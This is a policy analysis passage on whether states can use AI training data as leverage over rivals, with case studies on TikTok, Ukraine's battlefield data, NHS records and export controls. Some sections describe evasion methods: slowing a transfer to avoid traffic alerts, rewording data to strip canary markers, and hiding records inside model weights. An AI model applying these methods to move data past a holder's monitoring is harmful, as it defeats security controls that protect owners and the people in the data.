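Genomes are the only data here whose size makes them harder to copy, and even they are only slightly protected. Most researchers don't need the sequencing machine's raw output. They work from a list of the places where each person differs from a reference genome. Each list takes up a gigabyte or less, so half a million of them would cross the link in under five days. The model answers written by lawyers and doctors cost the most per item, but they are the easiest data to move. An employee could take them home on a USB stick, whereas a rival stealing a data centre would have to transport many lorryloads of hardware and supply a power station's worth of electricity to run it.

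Stealing a continuing supply of new data is harder than stealing existing data once. Copied data goes out of date, so thieves who need current data have to maintain access for months, and each time they copy more, the holder has another chance to notice.

### Where a holder could notice data moving

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five measures. Data producers would plant identifying markers, called canary tokens, in sensitive material. Developers would have to filter harmful content out of their training data. Large developers and vendors would report their datasets to an outside evaluator. Developers and vendors would protect data as carefully as labs protect finished models, and vendors would have to verify their customers' identities. They don't test any of these measures, and they have in mind a government regulating companies in its own jurisdiction.

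The measures proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues are of limited use for withholding data from a rival state. Filtering and reporting work only if the developer obeys, and here the developer is in the rival state. The order of the measures is also wrong for this purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with markers, because they are cheap and show how much unauthorised use there is, then add reporting and customer checks, and require better security only at the end, if necessary. A government that wants to withhold data has to start with security, because it can't recall data that has already been copied.

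Monitoring network traffic is the obvious way to detect a large transfer. A telecoms company can see which addresses exchange data, when, and how much, but it can't see the content because nearly all serious traffic is encrypted. It might notice 60 terabytes leaving a vendor's office for an unfamiliar address overnight. A thief could avoid this by spreading the transfer over thirty days, which would take about 185 megabits a second, roughly what 37 people use to watch high-definition video. Companies also send large encrypted backups to remote servers all day, so backups would cause most of the alerts from any system sensitive enough to detect the slower transfer.

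Some transfers never cross a border. If a vendor and a Chinese lab's subsidiary both rent space from the same cloud provider, the vendor can share a folder, and the lab can train on the data in a third country. Someone can also carry the data through an airport on drives. Traffic monitoring is much more useful at the edge of a single closed building, where the data holder knows what should leave and can block the rest.

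Vendors' sales records contain what the buyer got and what it paid, which network traffic hides. A know-your-customer rule requires the seller to establish who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. Banks have followed such rules for decades to prevent money laundering. Hausenloy and colleagues want data vendors to check a customer's identity against independent sources, keep secure records of the transaction and disclose the buyers of certain datasets to the government. They write that developers now have "untraceable access to immense datasets" through private deals. A know-your-customer rule would catch an American vendor that sells openly to a Chinese lab, and enforcing it wouldn't take many inspectors because there are so few large vendors.

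A rule requiring data vendors to check their customers would miss a buyer who uses a front company in Singapore, and it would miss resale. The seller knows only its first customer, who can pass on a copy and still keep the data. The Chinese merchants who resold the outputs of leading models already have some practice hiding buyers' identities. Hausenloy and colleagues would let regulators set the transaction size at which checks begin. A threshold in gigabytes would exempt expert answers, because the files are small. A threshold in dollars would work better, though a buyer could split an order among several vendors. The rule also would not bind a vendor in another country, or a retired banker in London who writes tasks for a Chinese platform. Whether the United States can legally restrict these sales is a separate question.

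The sales records could be more useful if an agreement required labs on both sides to declare their training datasets. An inspector could then compare the declarations with the vendors' books and ask about any purchase a lab had left out. The labs would probably resist, because a list of what a lab buys reveals what its models still do badly.

### Keeping the data inside

A secure access system avoids most of these problems by never handing over a copy of the data. Training in place, the arrangement for A's patient records, is one example. The host can log every visit and every file that leaves. If B trains a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, the finished model takes up 200 gigabytes. A host expecting a file of that size can block a 60-terabyte transfer.

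The weak point is the trained model, because it can carry data out. Models memorise some of their training data, and Hausenloy and colleagues note that researchers have extracted it even from models they could only query. A dishonest engineer could also write patient records directly into the model file in place of some of the model's numbers. A gigabyte of records would take up 0.5 per cent of a 200-gigabyte file, and the model would probably still work. The host therefore has to examine the code that produced the file as well as measure how much data leaves.

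B may not want A to examine its code or hold a copy of its model. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, partly addresses these concerns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how two parties can review code together and then run it on their private inputs, so that neither learns anything except the result. In A's data centre, B's model and A's records would both stay hidden, although B would still have to show A the training code. The board warns that this protection probably won't hold against every state, and A's government would have the machines in its own building. The board also lists the option of a neutral data centre, which the rivals would build and guard together. That might suit medical records, but it seems a lot of trouble for a dataset that B could replace for a few million dollars.

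### Markers and whistleblowers

If a copy of the data leaks, a marker planted in it may show where the copy came from. One such marker, a canary token, can be a string of 32 random characters that appears nowhere else. In the scheme that Hausenloy and colleagues outline, the producer puts the string in a sensitive document and registers it with a regulator. The regulator privately tells developers the string, and they must search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. The scheme relies on developers' honesty, because a lab that wants to use the document now knows which 32 characters to delete first.

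A state that wants leverage would do better to keep its markers secret and give each customer a different one. If a leaked copy is found, the marker identifies the customer that leaked it, and the holder can cut that customer off, though only after the data has been lost. But a stolen dataset is rarely found. A lab can train on it in private, which leaves the holder with only the finished model to examine, and that takes different methods. A lab can also have a model reword every document, which removes the marker and keeps most of the content.

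Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument records, such as why a company made a transfer and who approved it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists legal protection for them among four routes to verification, alongside audits by people, software records and hardware that attests to its own activity. Protecting whistleblowers costs much less than a neutral data centre. But the timing of their reports can't be planned, and reports tend to come years late and from people with grievances. Legal protection is also weakest for disclosures to a rival country, which are the ones an international agreement would most need. An engineer at a Chinese lab who told American inspectors about a hidden dataset would risk prosecution for passing on state secrets, and an American engineer who told Chinese inspectors might face a similar risk.

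### TikTok's American data

TikTok is probably the closest thing to a real test of whether rivals can keep data separate under monitoring. Its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, developed and maintained TikTok's video recommendation algorithm in China and trained it on data from more than 170 million American users. The US government wanted to keep that data from the Chinese authorities, because Chinese law can oblige companies to hand over their data. So the two sides had to find out whether a company from one country could, under supervision, keep using another country's data to improve a model.

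The dispute began in 2019, when the American committee that reviews foreign investments identified ByteDance's purchase of the app Musical.ly as a security risk, according to Malwarebytes' *TikTok narrowly avoids a US ban* (2026). In August 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business and give up the data. ByteDance sued, and through 2021 and 2022 it negotiated with the Biden administration over a security agreement that would let it keep the app. TikTok called its plan Project Texas and started building parts of it during the talks.

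The plan combined several of the controls described above. A separate American subsidiary would look after the protected data. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and the recommendation algorithm in its cloud and review the app's source code, with 180 days for the first review. ByteDance's staff could access some protected data through limited procedures, and certain excepted data could still go to ByteDance. If TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data, the government could order a temporary shutdown, which TikTok called a "kill switch".

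TikTok said in its 2024 court petition that it had spent more than $2 billion on the system, though it had a strong incentive to overstate the figure. Officials held dozens of meetings over more than two years and considered scores of drafts. Full separation would have cost more. TikTok's lawyers told the court that the platform consists of millions of lines of code and that rebuilding it was "not remotely feasible" under the law's restrictions, CBS News reported. The company's witnesses added that TikTok could not compete with its rivals unless the American app and the global platform shared data.

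The government rejected the plan, concluding that it would have required trusting ByteDance. Its reasons appear in the judgment of the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington that heard TikTok's challenge to a later law. Officials said they could not monitor whether ByteDance complied and therefore could not deter it from cheating. They doubted that Oracle could review the code adequately, even with its considerable resources, and thought China could exert influence through commercial features that no code review would reveal. They expected the American subsidiary's staff to give in to pressure from ByteDance. They considered the shutdown power too narrow because it depended on specific breaches, which they were not confident they could detect.

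These are predictions about a system that never fully operated under government supervision, and the court did not test them. It accepted that the plan would reduce the risk somewhat, but deferred to the government on whether that was enough. The *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) took the other side, arguing that the agreement offered "unprecedented safeguards". Both views could be right, since safeguards can be the strongest ever offered and still be too weak to stop a hostile state.

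The reported leaks are stronger evidence. Former TikTok employees disclosed that colleagues had shared American users' data on internal communication systems that ByteDance's staff in China could open. They also said that the American subsidiary had approved sending data to China several times. Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026) relays a New York Post interview in which a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gives a similar account and says the exposed information included Social Security and bank account numbers. The official is anonymous, and some of these transfers may have happened before the Project Texas controls existed. People pasted records into a chat program while doing their jobs, so the data got out without anyone breaking into Oracle's cloud. The leaks became known through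 former employees rather than through traffic monitoring or code review.

ByteDance also seems to have valued the flow of data. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that ByteDance would not agree to stop collecting American users' data or sending it to China to train the algorithm. This supports the idea that continuing access can be valuable to a Chinese technology company. It also casts doubt on separation, because a company that wanted to train on the data would not promise to leave it where it was.

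Congress then gave up on monitoring and required a change of owner. A law passed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business or lose it, and a sale would count only if it ruled out any agreement with ByteDance on data sharing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but Trump granted several, and the deal closed a year late (Cloudwards, *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*). A cut-off would have taken the app away from 170 million Americans, including many voters. Hesitating to carry out a threat like this lowers *p* in the inequality, and here the delay was public and lasted a year.

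The TikTok joint venture that took over in January 2026, in a deal worth about $14 billion, closely resembles the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). It keeps American users' data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's code and retrains the algorithm on American data. The main change is the ownership. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and others hold 80.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). According to a memo described by Fortune (2025), affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold 30.1%, which is part of the 80.1%, and Americans would have a majority on the seven-member board.

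Some connections between ByteDance and the American app remain. ByteDance's own American companies still run advertising and e-commerce and make sure that the app works with the global one. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) found it unclear who owns the algorithm, which Beijing had earlier vowed not to let ByteDance sell. Oracle stores the data, validates the security measures and owns part of the business. This gives it a conflict of interest as a monitor, since it would lose money by reporting a serious breach.

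In July 2026, the Justice Department nevertheless concluded that TikTok now functions independently of ByteDance, and on 11 August the White House lifted the ban on the app on federal devices (The Straits Times, *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices*, 2026). Techdirt, a technology blog that had always considered the fears overblown, objected that ByteDance still owned 19.9% and that users had kept the same app. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China Daily, quoted experts who thought the restrictions had depended on ownership and geopolitics. Both outlets have an interest in making these arguments. No published audit seems to show whether the data has stopped reaching China, so the official conclusion is based largely on the change of ownership and the new owners' account of the controls.

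Later that month, the government gave up some of the monitoring it already had. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy case, and Raw Story reports that $100 million of this was paid to end a 2019 order requiring TikTok to accept independent monitoring of its data practices. A Justice Department official defended the settlement by saying that the company had a new owner and had changed how it handles data, but outsiders now have one fewer way to check whether it has.

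Training in place would be easier to supervise than TikTok in some respects. A medical training job runs in one building for a few weeks and produces one file, whereas a social network transfers data constantly, and thousands of employees in several countries need some of it to do their work. B's engineers also have no reason to discuss individual patients, and the host can refuse the next job without disrupting a service used by 170 million people. However, the United States had advantages over ByteDance that A might not have over B. TikTok's American company was subject to American courts, Oracle was an American firm, and former employees could talk to American investigators. Even so, officials did not believe they would notice a violation. If A allows the trained model to be sent to B, it will have none of these advantages once B receives it.

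## Why some data holders keep their leverage and others lose it

A data holder can lose its leverage even if the data never leaks, because the recipient may learn what it needs and have no reason to come back. Once the recipient has trained a model on a fixed archive, such as a collection of satellite photographs, the holder has nothing left to withdraw. The recipient has a reason to return if the holder keeps collecting new data, because next year's data will contain something that last year's did not.

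How much leverage a flow gives depends on how quickly old data loses its value. Suppose access is worth 100 a year to a recipient, and that old data, along with any model trained on it, loses half its value each year. In the first year after a cut-off, the recipient still gets 50 from what it has and loses the other 50. It loses 75 in the second year and 87.5 in the third, for a cut-off loss of 212.5 over three years. If old data loses only 5% of its value each year, the loss over the same period is about 29. In general, if access is worth *V* a year and old data loses a share *d* of its value each year, the loss in year *t* is

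*V* × [1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ].

The last column of the table covers a recipient that keeps nothing, because it only ever looked things up in the holder's database.

| Year after the cut-off | Old data loses 50% a year | Old data loses 5% a year | Recipient keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Second | 75 | 9.75 | 100 |
| Third | 87.5 | 14.26 | 100 |
| Total | 212.5 | 29.01 | 300 |

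Data that ages slowly eventually gives the holder some leverage. At 5% a year, the total loss reaches about 238 after ten years, but few governments would change their conduct now to avoid a loss that builds so gradually.

The cost of replacing the data limits all these losses. If the recipient can build its own source in a year for 80, it loses 50 while it waits, for a total of 130 instead of 212.5. If old data loses only 5% of its value a year, the recipient wouldn't build its own source, because it would be paying 80 to avoid losing 24 over the following two years.

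### Renewal, control and the stage of training

*How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* (Ward-Jackson, 2026) argues that data gives lasting leverage only if it is continually renewed and access to it passes through one institution that can enforce terms. Readings from factory sensors meet the first condition but usually fail the second, because thousands of private firms own the sensors and a lab refused by one firm can ask another.

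The essay is about middle powers that want access to the best American models, but its reasoning also applies to a state that wants safety commitments. It ranks four ways of using data by how much leverage each leaves the holder:

- Pre-training is the worst, because the holder's bargaining position collapses when the run ends.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on specialised data, is somewhat better. Each new round needs fresh data, though a more capable model may eventually stop needing it.
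- Live retrieval, as with the reference library in the patient-records example, is much better, because the model needs the holder's database for every answer.
- Deployment data also ranks high. This is the record that an AI agent creates while it works inside an institution, including where it fails and where people have to correct it. Labs want such records to improve their next model.

The ranking seems to be right about pre-training and to overrate the last two slightly. A recipient can save the answers it retrieves. If its users send 10,000 questions a day and each question returns five records, it will receive more than 18 million records in a year, though many will be repeats. The holder can limit the number of questions or return summaries, but either limit makes the service less useful. A state that distrusts the holder will also pay less for a service that can stop overnight, and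 it will probably keep a substitute ready.

Countries often don't have enough control over deployment data to keep their leverage. A lab whose agent works in one country's hospitals can learn similar things from hospitals elsewhere. The lab's next model also keeps whatever it learns from corrections made in those hospitals, even if the country later cuts off access.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

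Ukraine comes closest to meeting both conditions. In February 2025, Trump told the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, "you don't have the cards". That August, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, told Reuters that Ukraine's battlefield data was one of its "cards" (*Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support*). Ukraine had carefully logged statistics and millions of hours of aerial combat footage, and Fedorov said it was still working out how to share them.

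Ukraine had already shared some data, and it can't take back whatever it sent. Under a June 2025 agreement, it was to supply front-line datasets for use on British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Ukraine had also previously given allies combat data for training AI, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026).

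Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 and promised a different system, in which allies would train their software on Ukrainian data (Hunder, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, 2026). The cabinet adopted the rules on 12 March. Fedorov announced that day that partners could train models on constantly updated datasets without Ukraine giving away sensitive data (Hunder, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Ward-Jackson describes this as an offer to American AI partners, but RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) quotes a wider invitation to Ukrainian companies and international partners in general.

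The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's platform, Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system, and the ministry keeps adding more. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the ministry says a private company would find it virtually impossible to build a comparable dataset. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but few companies can send thousands of drones over a battlefield.

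The platform uses training in place, much as country A did with its patient records. Developers send their training code to the platform instead of handling the footage themselves, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary of the March rules, sets out how companies get access. A company writes to the ministry, which has 30 days to check its eligibility, including any sanctions or links with Russia. The two then sign an agreement that sets where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, how the ministry will monitor compliance and who is liable for a breach.

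The rules forbid any direct access that would let a company extract or copy the data. This matters because the dataset is small enough to copy quickly. At half a megabyte each, 5 million frames take up 2.5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could transfer in 33 minutes.

The rules also count an AI model developed under the scheme as a military good, which the ministry can send abroad only with a permit from Ukraine's export control service. Ukraine therefore appears to have a second chance to refuse, after a foreign company has trained its model and before the model leaves the country. It has no obvious way to recall the model after that.

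#### Who joined, and what Ukraine received

Ukraine agreed in April 2026 to give German companies data from DELTA and other military systems, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). On 24 August, Britain became the first foreign country to secure access to Avengers Labs. Fedorov had left the defence ministry by then, so the data-sharing policy continued under a new minister.

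A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to compete for places, with a focus on drones that keep working when they lose communications or satellite navigation. YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that the winners would have to wait a few weeks for Ukrainian export clearance. Neither government seems to have named the winners by early December.

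It is less clear what Ukraine received. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) says that "in return" Britain will back Ukraine with its universities, researchers and technology companies, but gives no sum of money or deadline. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed, promises to respect each side's sovereignty over its data but creates no legal obligations.

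Britain had also just allowed the missile manufacturer MBDA to release classified information about British components of the long-range SCALP missile. DroneXL (2026) treats this as part of what Britain gave in exchange for access to Avengers Labs. Britain mentioned the two decisions together in its announcement but didn't say that one was in exchange for the other. It had been arming Ukraine for years before it could use Avengers Labs, so it might have allowed the release anyway.

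Ukraine also gains from what its partners build. Fedorov's stated aim was to develop AI faster for use against Russia, which may matter more to Kyiv than any concession it could win by withholding data. If so, Ukraine would hurt its own war effort by shutting partners out.

The published results all come from the ministry and concern Ukrainian users. By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and soldiers were using three of the resulting products at the front. A detection system trained on the data processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, though the ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate. YAC News also reports a claim that such tools have cut the time analysts spend searching footage by up to 90%. These figures suggest that the data is useful, but they don't measure how much worse a model becomes after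 a year without new frames, which determines how much a user loses when cut off.

#### How strong Ukraine's position is

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the fullest argument that the scheme creates leverage. Partners can't take the videos home, so they have to keep dealing with Ukraine. One centre in the defence ministry manages the data and can change or withdraw permission to use it. The war keeps producing new footage, so a partner that leaves also loses the footage it needs to keep its models current.

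Steckler and Winter-Levy also concede that battlefield data loses value as wars change, that synthetic data is improving, and that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own. They answer that American and Israeli footage comes mostly from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents, so it can't replace a record of conventional war between two armies that use many drones. This is persuasive for now, but the United States may be able to collect more data than it does. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the navy captures only a tiny share of it.

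The most important limit on Ukraine's leverage is that it can't credibly threaten to withhold access outright, because it depends on far more powerful partners. It can only make leaving less attractive to them. Ukraine doesn't seem to have cut anyone off, so its power to do so remains untested. The partners are also allies that want Ukraine to win. The rules exclude Russia, and the scheme doesn't require any hostile state to limit its own AI development.

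Ukraine's control over the data is less complete than Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest. In the Euromaidan Press article *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, the founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company working in Ukraine, said its AI had trained on "millions" of videos. This was within days of the March announcement, so the company must have had another source. Individual military units also keep footage. Russia films the same war from the other side. It is behind in organising its footage, but the article suggests that China might offer it cloud storage in exchange for useful data. Chinese labs could then learn from much the same battles, even though Ukraine would never give them access to its own data.

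Data holders also lose some leverage once a model has been trained on their data, because the model retains much of the data's value. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast that value falls. Ward-Jackson argues that a model trained on footage from 2023 is materially less useful in the electronic warfare of 2025, and C-UAS Hub mentions reports that drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks. But tanks look much the same from year to year, and a model that finds them by sight doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam. Some of the data probably becomes outdated within weeks, while some stays useful for years.

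To see what difference this makes, suppose that 60 of the 100 in the earlier example comes from recognising things that change slowly, at 5% a year, and 40 from things that change quickly, at 50%. The cut-off loss over three years is then

0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 212.5 ≈ 102.

This is less than half the figure for data that all ages quickly. Ukraine lowers it slightly further by delaying the data's release to protect troops who are still fighting.

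Some partners may hardly need new data. In one British pilot, Ukrainian data and British technology turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at a military base. The way people approach a fence in England won't change every six weeks, so the system could keep working for years after Ukraine stopped supplying data.

The supply of new footage also depends on the war. If the fighting stops, Ukraine will still have the world's largest collection of such footage, but it will no longer grow, and partners that have already trained models on it will have less reason to return.

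Steckler and Winter-Levy hope that other countries can copy the approach, and suggest using sensor data from Germany's small and medium-sized manufacturers and Japan's precision factories. Manufacturers keep producing such data even in peacetime. But it belongs to many private companies, so a government would first have to persuade or compel them to share it through one institution. Ukraine's defence ministry could skip this step for DELTA because it already ran the system.

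### Britain's health records

The National Health Service (NHS) seems at first better placed than Ukraine to keep its leverage, because its patients produce new records every day and will continue to do so in peacetime. Ward-Jackson notes that if the government combined these records, one institution could have legal custody of data on enough people to study almost any clinical question.

Britain's leverage is weaker because medical knowledge ages slowly. Ward-Jackson expects that a leading lab could learn so much from one large training run that it might not miss the updates for years. A tumour looks the same on a scan in 2029 as in 2026. A model does gradually get worse as hospitals buy new scanners, doctors prescribe new drugs and new diseases appear, but the loss is probably closer to 5% a year than to 50%. On the earlier figures, Britain would then have a cut-off loss of about 29 to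 bargain with. To keep its leverage, a data holder therefore needs a continual supply of new data that the recipient would be noticeably worse off without.

Ward-Jackson's remedy is to train models only on NHS infrastructure and make the deal a continuing relationship, with models that query the records live. This would help the NHS keep its leverage where doctors need current information, such as the side effects of a drug that came out six months ago. It wouldn't help much with reading scans, since a trained model can do that without looking anything up.

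Britain could also keep the trained model and let foreign hospitals send in scans and get back a diagnosis. It could then cut off all access at once. But the buyer could save the diagnoses and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The buyer would also have to send its patients' scans to a foreign government's computers. Buyers have less reason to make promises in return when Britain keeps more of the value for itself.

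No single body controls access to NHS patient records yet. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separate health services, and in England each general practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records. Ward-Jackson leaves open whether a fully centralised dataset is politically achievable. Patients who agreed to share their records for research might object to the government using those records to bargain with a foreign power.

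Even a centralised dataset would have competitors. Ward-Jackson argues that the United States can't replicate NHS data because it has no national health service. That is true for data on the whole population, but the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national hospital system with about nine million people enrolled and electronic records going back decades. Its patients are disproportionately older men, so the records are of little use for studying childbirth or childhood illness, but they would still cover much of what a lab would need on heart disease or cancer.

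### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures that scientists have determined by experiment and deposited since 1971. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Replacing the archive's first 200,000 structures would cost about $20 billion, at roughly $100,000 each, and no country could quickly recreate half a century of work, however much it spent. Scientists also add new structures every week.

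The archive gives nobody leverage, because anyone can download all of it. Partner organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan maintain it together, so none of them could close it alone.

If the United States stopped sharing new protein structures, other countries would keep the existing ones and could go on adding their own. They would also keep AlphaFold, a model trained on the shared archive, whose developers have released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. These predictions cannot always replace experimental work, but they supply part of what researchers used to need from new experiments, so researchers would lose less if American deposits stopped.

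A government can't easily solve this by building a closed version. Ward-Jackson argues that scientists contribute and label such data largely because everyone can use it, and that the data is valuable only because people in many countries take part. A national archive that refused foreign users would probably attract fewer deposits from abroad, and some of the country's own scientists would send their work elsewhere. The government would control the archive, but its rivals would have much less reason to want access to it.

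## Export controls as a precedent for restricting data

No government seems to have restricted training data to win a promise from a rival, but governments have restricted exports of software, chips and metals for decades. They used most of these controls for denial, which means keeping a rival behind. A conditional threat is instead meant to change what the rival does, and it works only if the state making it will lift the restriction once the rival complies.

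Suppose the United States bans sales of training environments to Chinese labs. If the aim is denial, the ban succeeds for as long as Chinese agents remain worse at office work than American ones, and a Chinese promise about safety is no reason to end it. If the ban is a conditional threat, the United States sets a condition, such as declaring large training runs, and lets sales resume once inspectors confirm the declarations. The text of the ban could be the same in both cases, so China would have to guess which purpose it served.

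That guess matters because a recipient that expects to lose access anyway has no reason to behave well. Let *u* be the chance that it loses access even though it keeps its promise. Leaving leaks aside, it complies only if

(*p* − *u*) × *L* > *G*.

In the earlier example, where *p* was 25%, *L* had to exceed 40. If *u* is 15%, *L* has to exceed 100. If *u* is also 25%, no loss is large enough, because honesty doesn't make access any safer.

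Laws can keep *u* high. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union because it restricted emigration. Russia allowed free emigration in the early 1990s, but Congress didn't repeal the provision for Russia until 2012. A president can lift an executive order much faster, though the next president can restore it just as fast.

### Encryption software

Encryption software is the closest precedent, because it is a small file that anyone can easily copy. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. That was enough to stop a casual snooper but not an intelligence agency. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so nobody could search through all the 128-bit keys available to products the same companies sold in the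 US.

The controls never fully prevented people abroad from getting strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. Foreign programmers also wrote their own software. Two Australians released SSLeay, a free library that let any company build strong encryption into its products. It later became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

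In late 1996, the Clinton administration began using export controls in a way much closer to a conditional threat. It let companies export encryption products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a way for investigators to obtain a user's key. The government renewed permission every six months if the company had met its milestones. Using data access as leverage would require almost exactly this arrangement, with a state in place of the company.

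The key recovery condition failed partly because the reward for meeting it, permission to export 56-bit products, lost its value. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later, the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000, it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. American companies had lobbied hard for this because the controls were helping foreign competitors take sales from them.

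The export controls on encryption were also at risk in court. In May 1999, an appeals panel ruled that the controls on source code violated the right to free speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Restrictions on American training data would raise the same constitutional question, since much of that data is text and code.

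The comparison with encryption fits some data better than other data. Textbooks already described strong encryption methods, so a foreign programmer needed only skill to write a substitute. Skilled people can also write their own coding and mathematics tasks, but no rival, however skilled, can write forty years of patient records from scratch.

### Model weights

A model's weights are numbers set during training and stored in a file, so a control on them faces the same copying problem as a control on data. The United States briefly adopted such a control in January 2025, as part of a wider rule on AI chips called the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one.

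Those exemptions avoided the worst mistake of the encryption controls, which restricted American products that foreigners could match. A sensible control on training data would need a similar test, because stopping a vendor from selling tasks that are no better than free ones would achieve nothing. But that test would be hard to write, because a dataset's size is a poor measure of its value.

China's commerce ministry objected to the framework the day it was released, saying it would harm companies around the world, including American ones (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025)). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the control on weights never had a real test.

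Under the same framework, the United States offered conditional access to advanced chips to countries it partly trusted, but sought to deny China access. Most countries faced a cap on how many advanced chips they could import, and a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and security.

### Chips

The United States began its broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. He was clearly stating a goal of denial, which no promise by China could have satisfied because China's progress was itself the problem.

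The controls made compute scarce in China. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), by BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that Chinese AI companies have responded with their own innovations. Enforcement has been patchy. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours stricter controls, found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, gets round the controls by renting chips through the cloud, and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

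In 2025, the controls also became a bargaining tool. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and allowed them again in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Any offer of access has this weakness, because the recipient may decide that depending on the supplier is worse than doing without.

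Washington later went further by reopening a route for sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, these sales help Chinese companies offset their shortage of compute in the short term, even as Congress grows more interested in restricting cloud access. The report concludes that these "mixed signals" leave the purpose of the controls unclear. By November 2026, the Commerce Department was tightening access again.

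This history makes *u* hard for China to estimate. A Chinese official considering a safety promise in exchange for chips would have seen Washington ban a chip, lift the ban, allow a better chip and then tighten the rules, for reasons that had little to do with China's conduct on AI safety.

Selling chips also gives up leverage, since a chip that has reached China keeps working for years. If the chip is rented out through the cloud instead, the owner can end access in minutes. Renting is therefore better for making a conditional threat, just as letting others train on a dataset where it is held is better than handing it over. Congress, however, worries about the cloud as a loophole in a policy of denial.

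### Rare earths

China's October 2025 controls on rare earths are the clearest recent case of a government imposing a restriction and then lifting it in exchange for concessions. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines.

On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company they own 50% or more of, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. China announced new export controls ten days later, according to the Chinese trade scholar Cui in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The controls covered rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials, and for some items they applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. A ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response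 to the American rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). According to Geopolitechs, China modelled the foreign reach of its rules on American controls that had kept Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment out of China.

Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of October. They agreed on a trade truce:

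- China suspended the October controls from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports.
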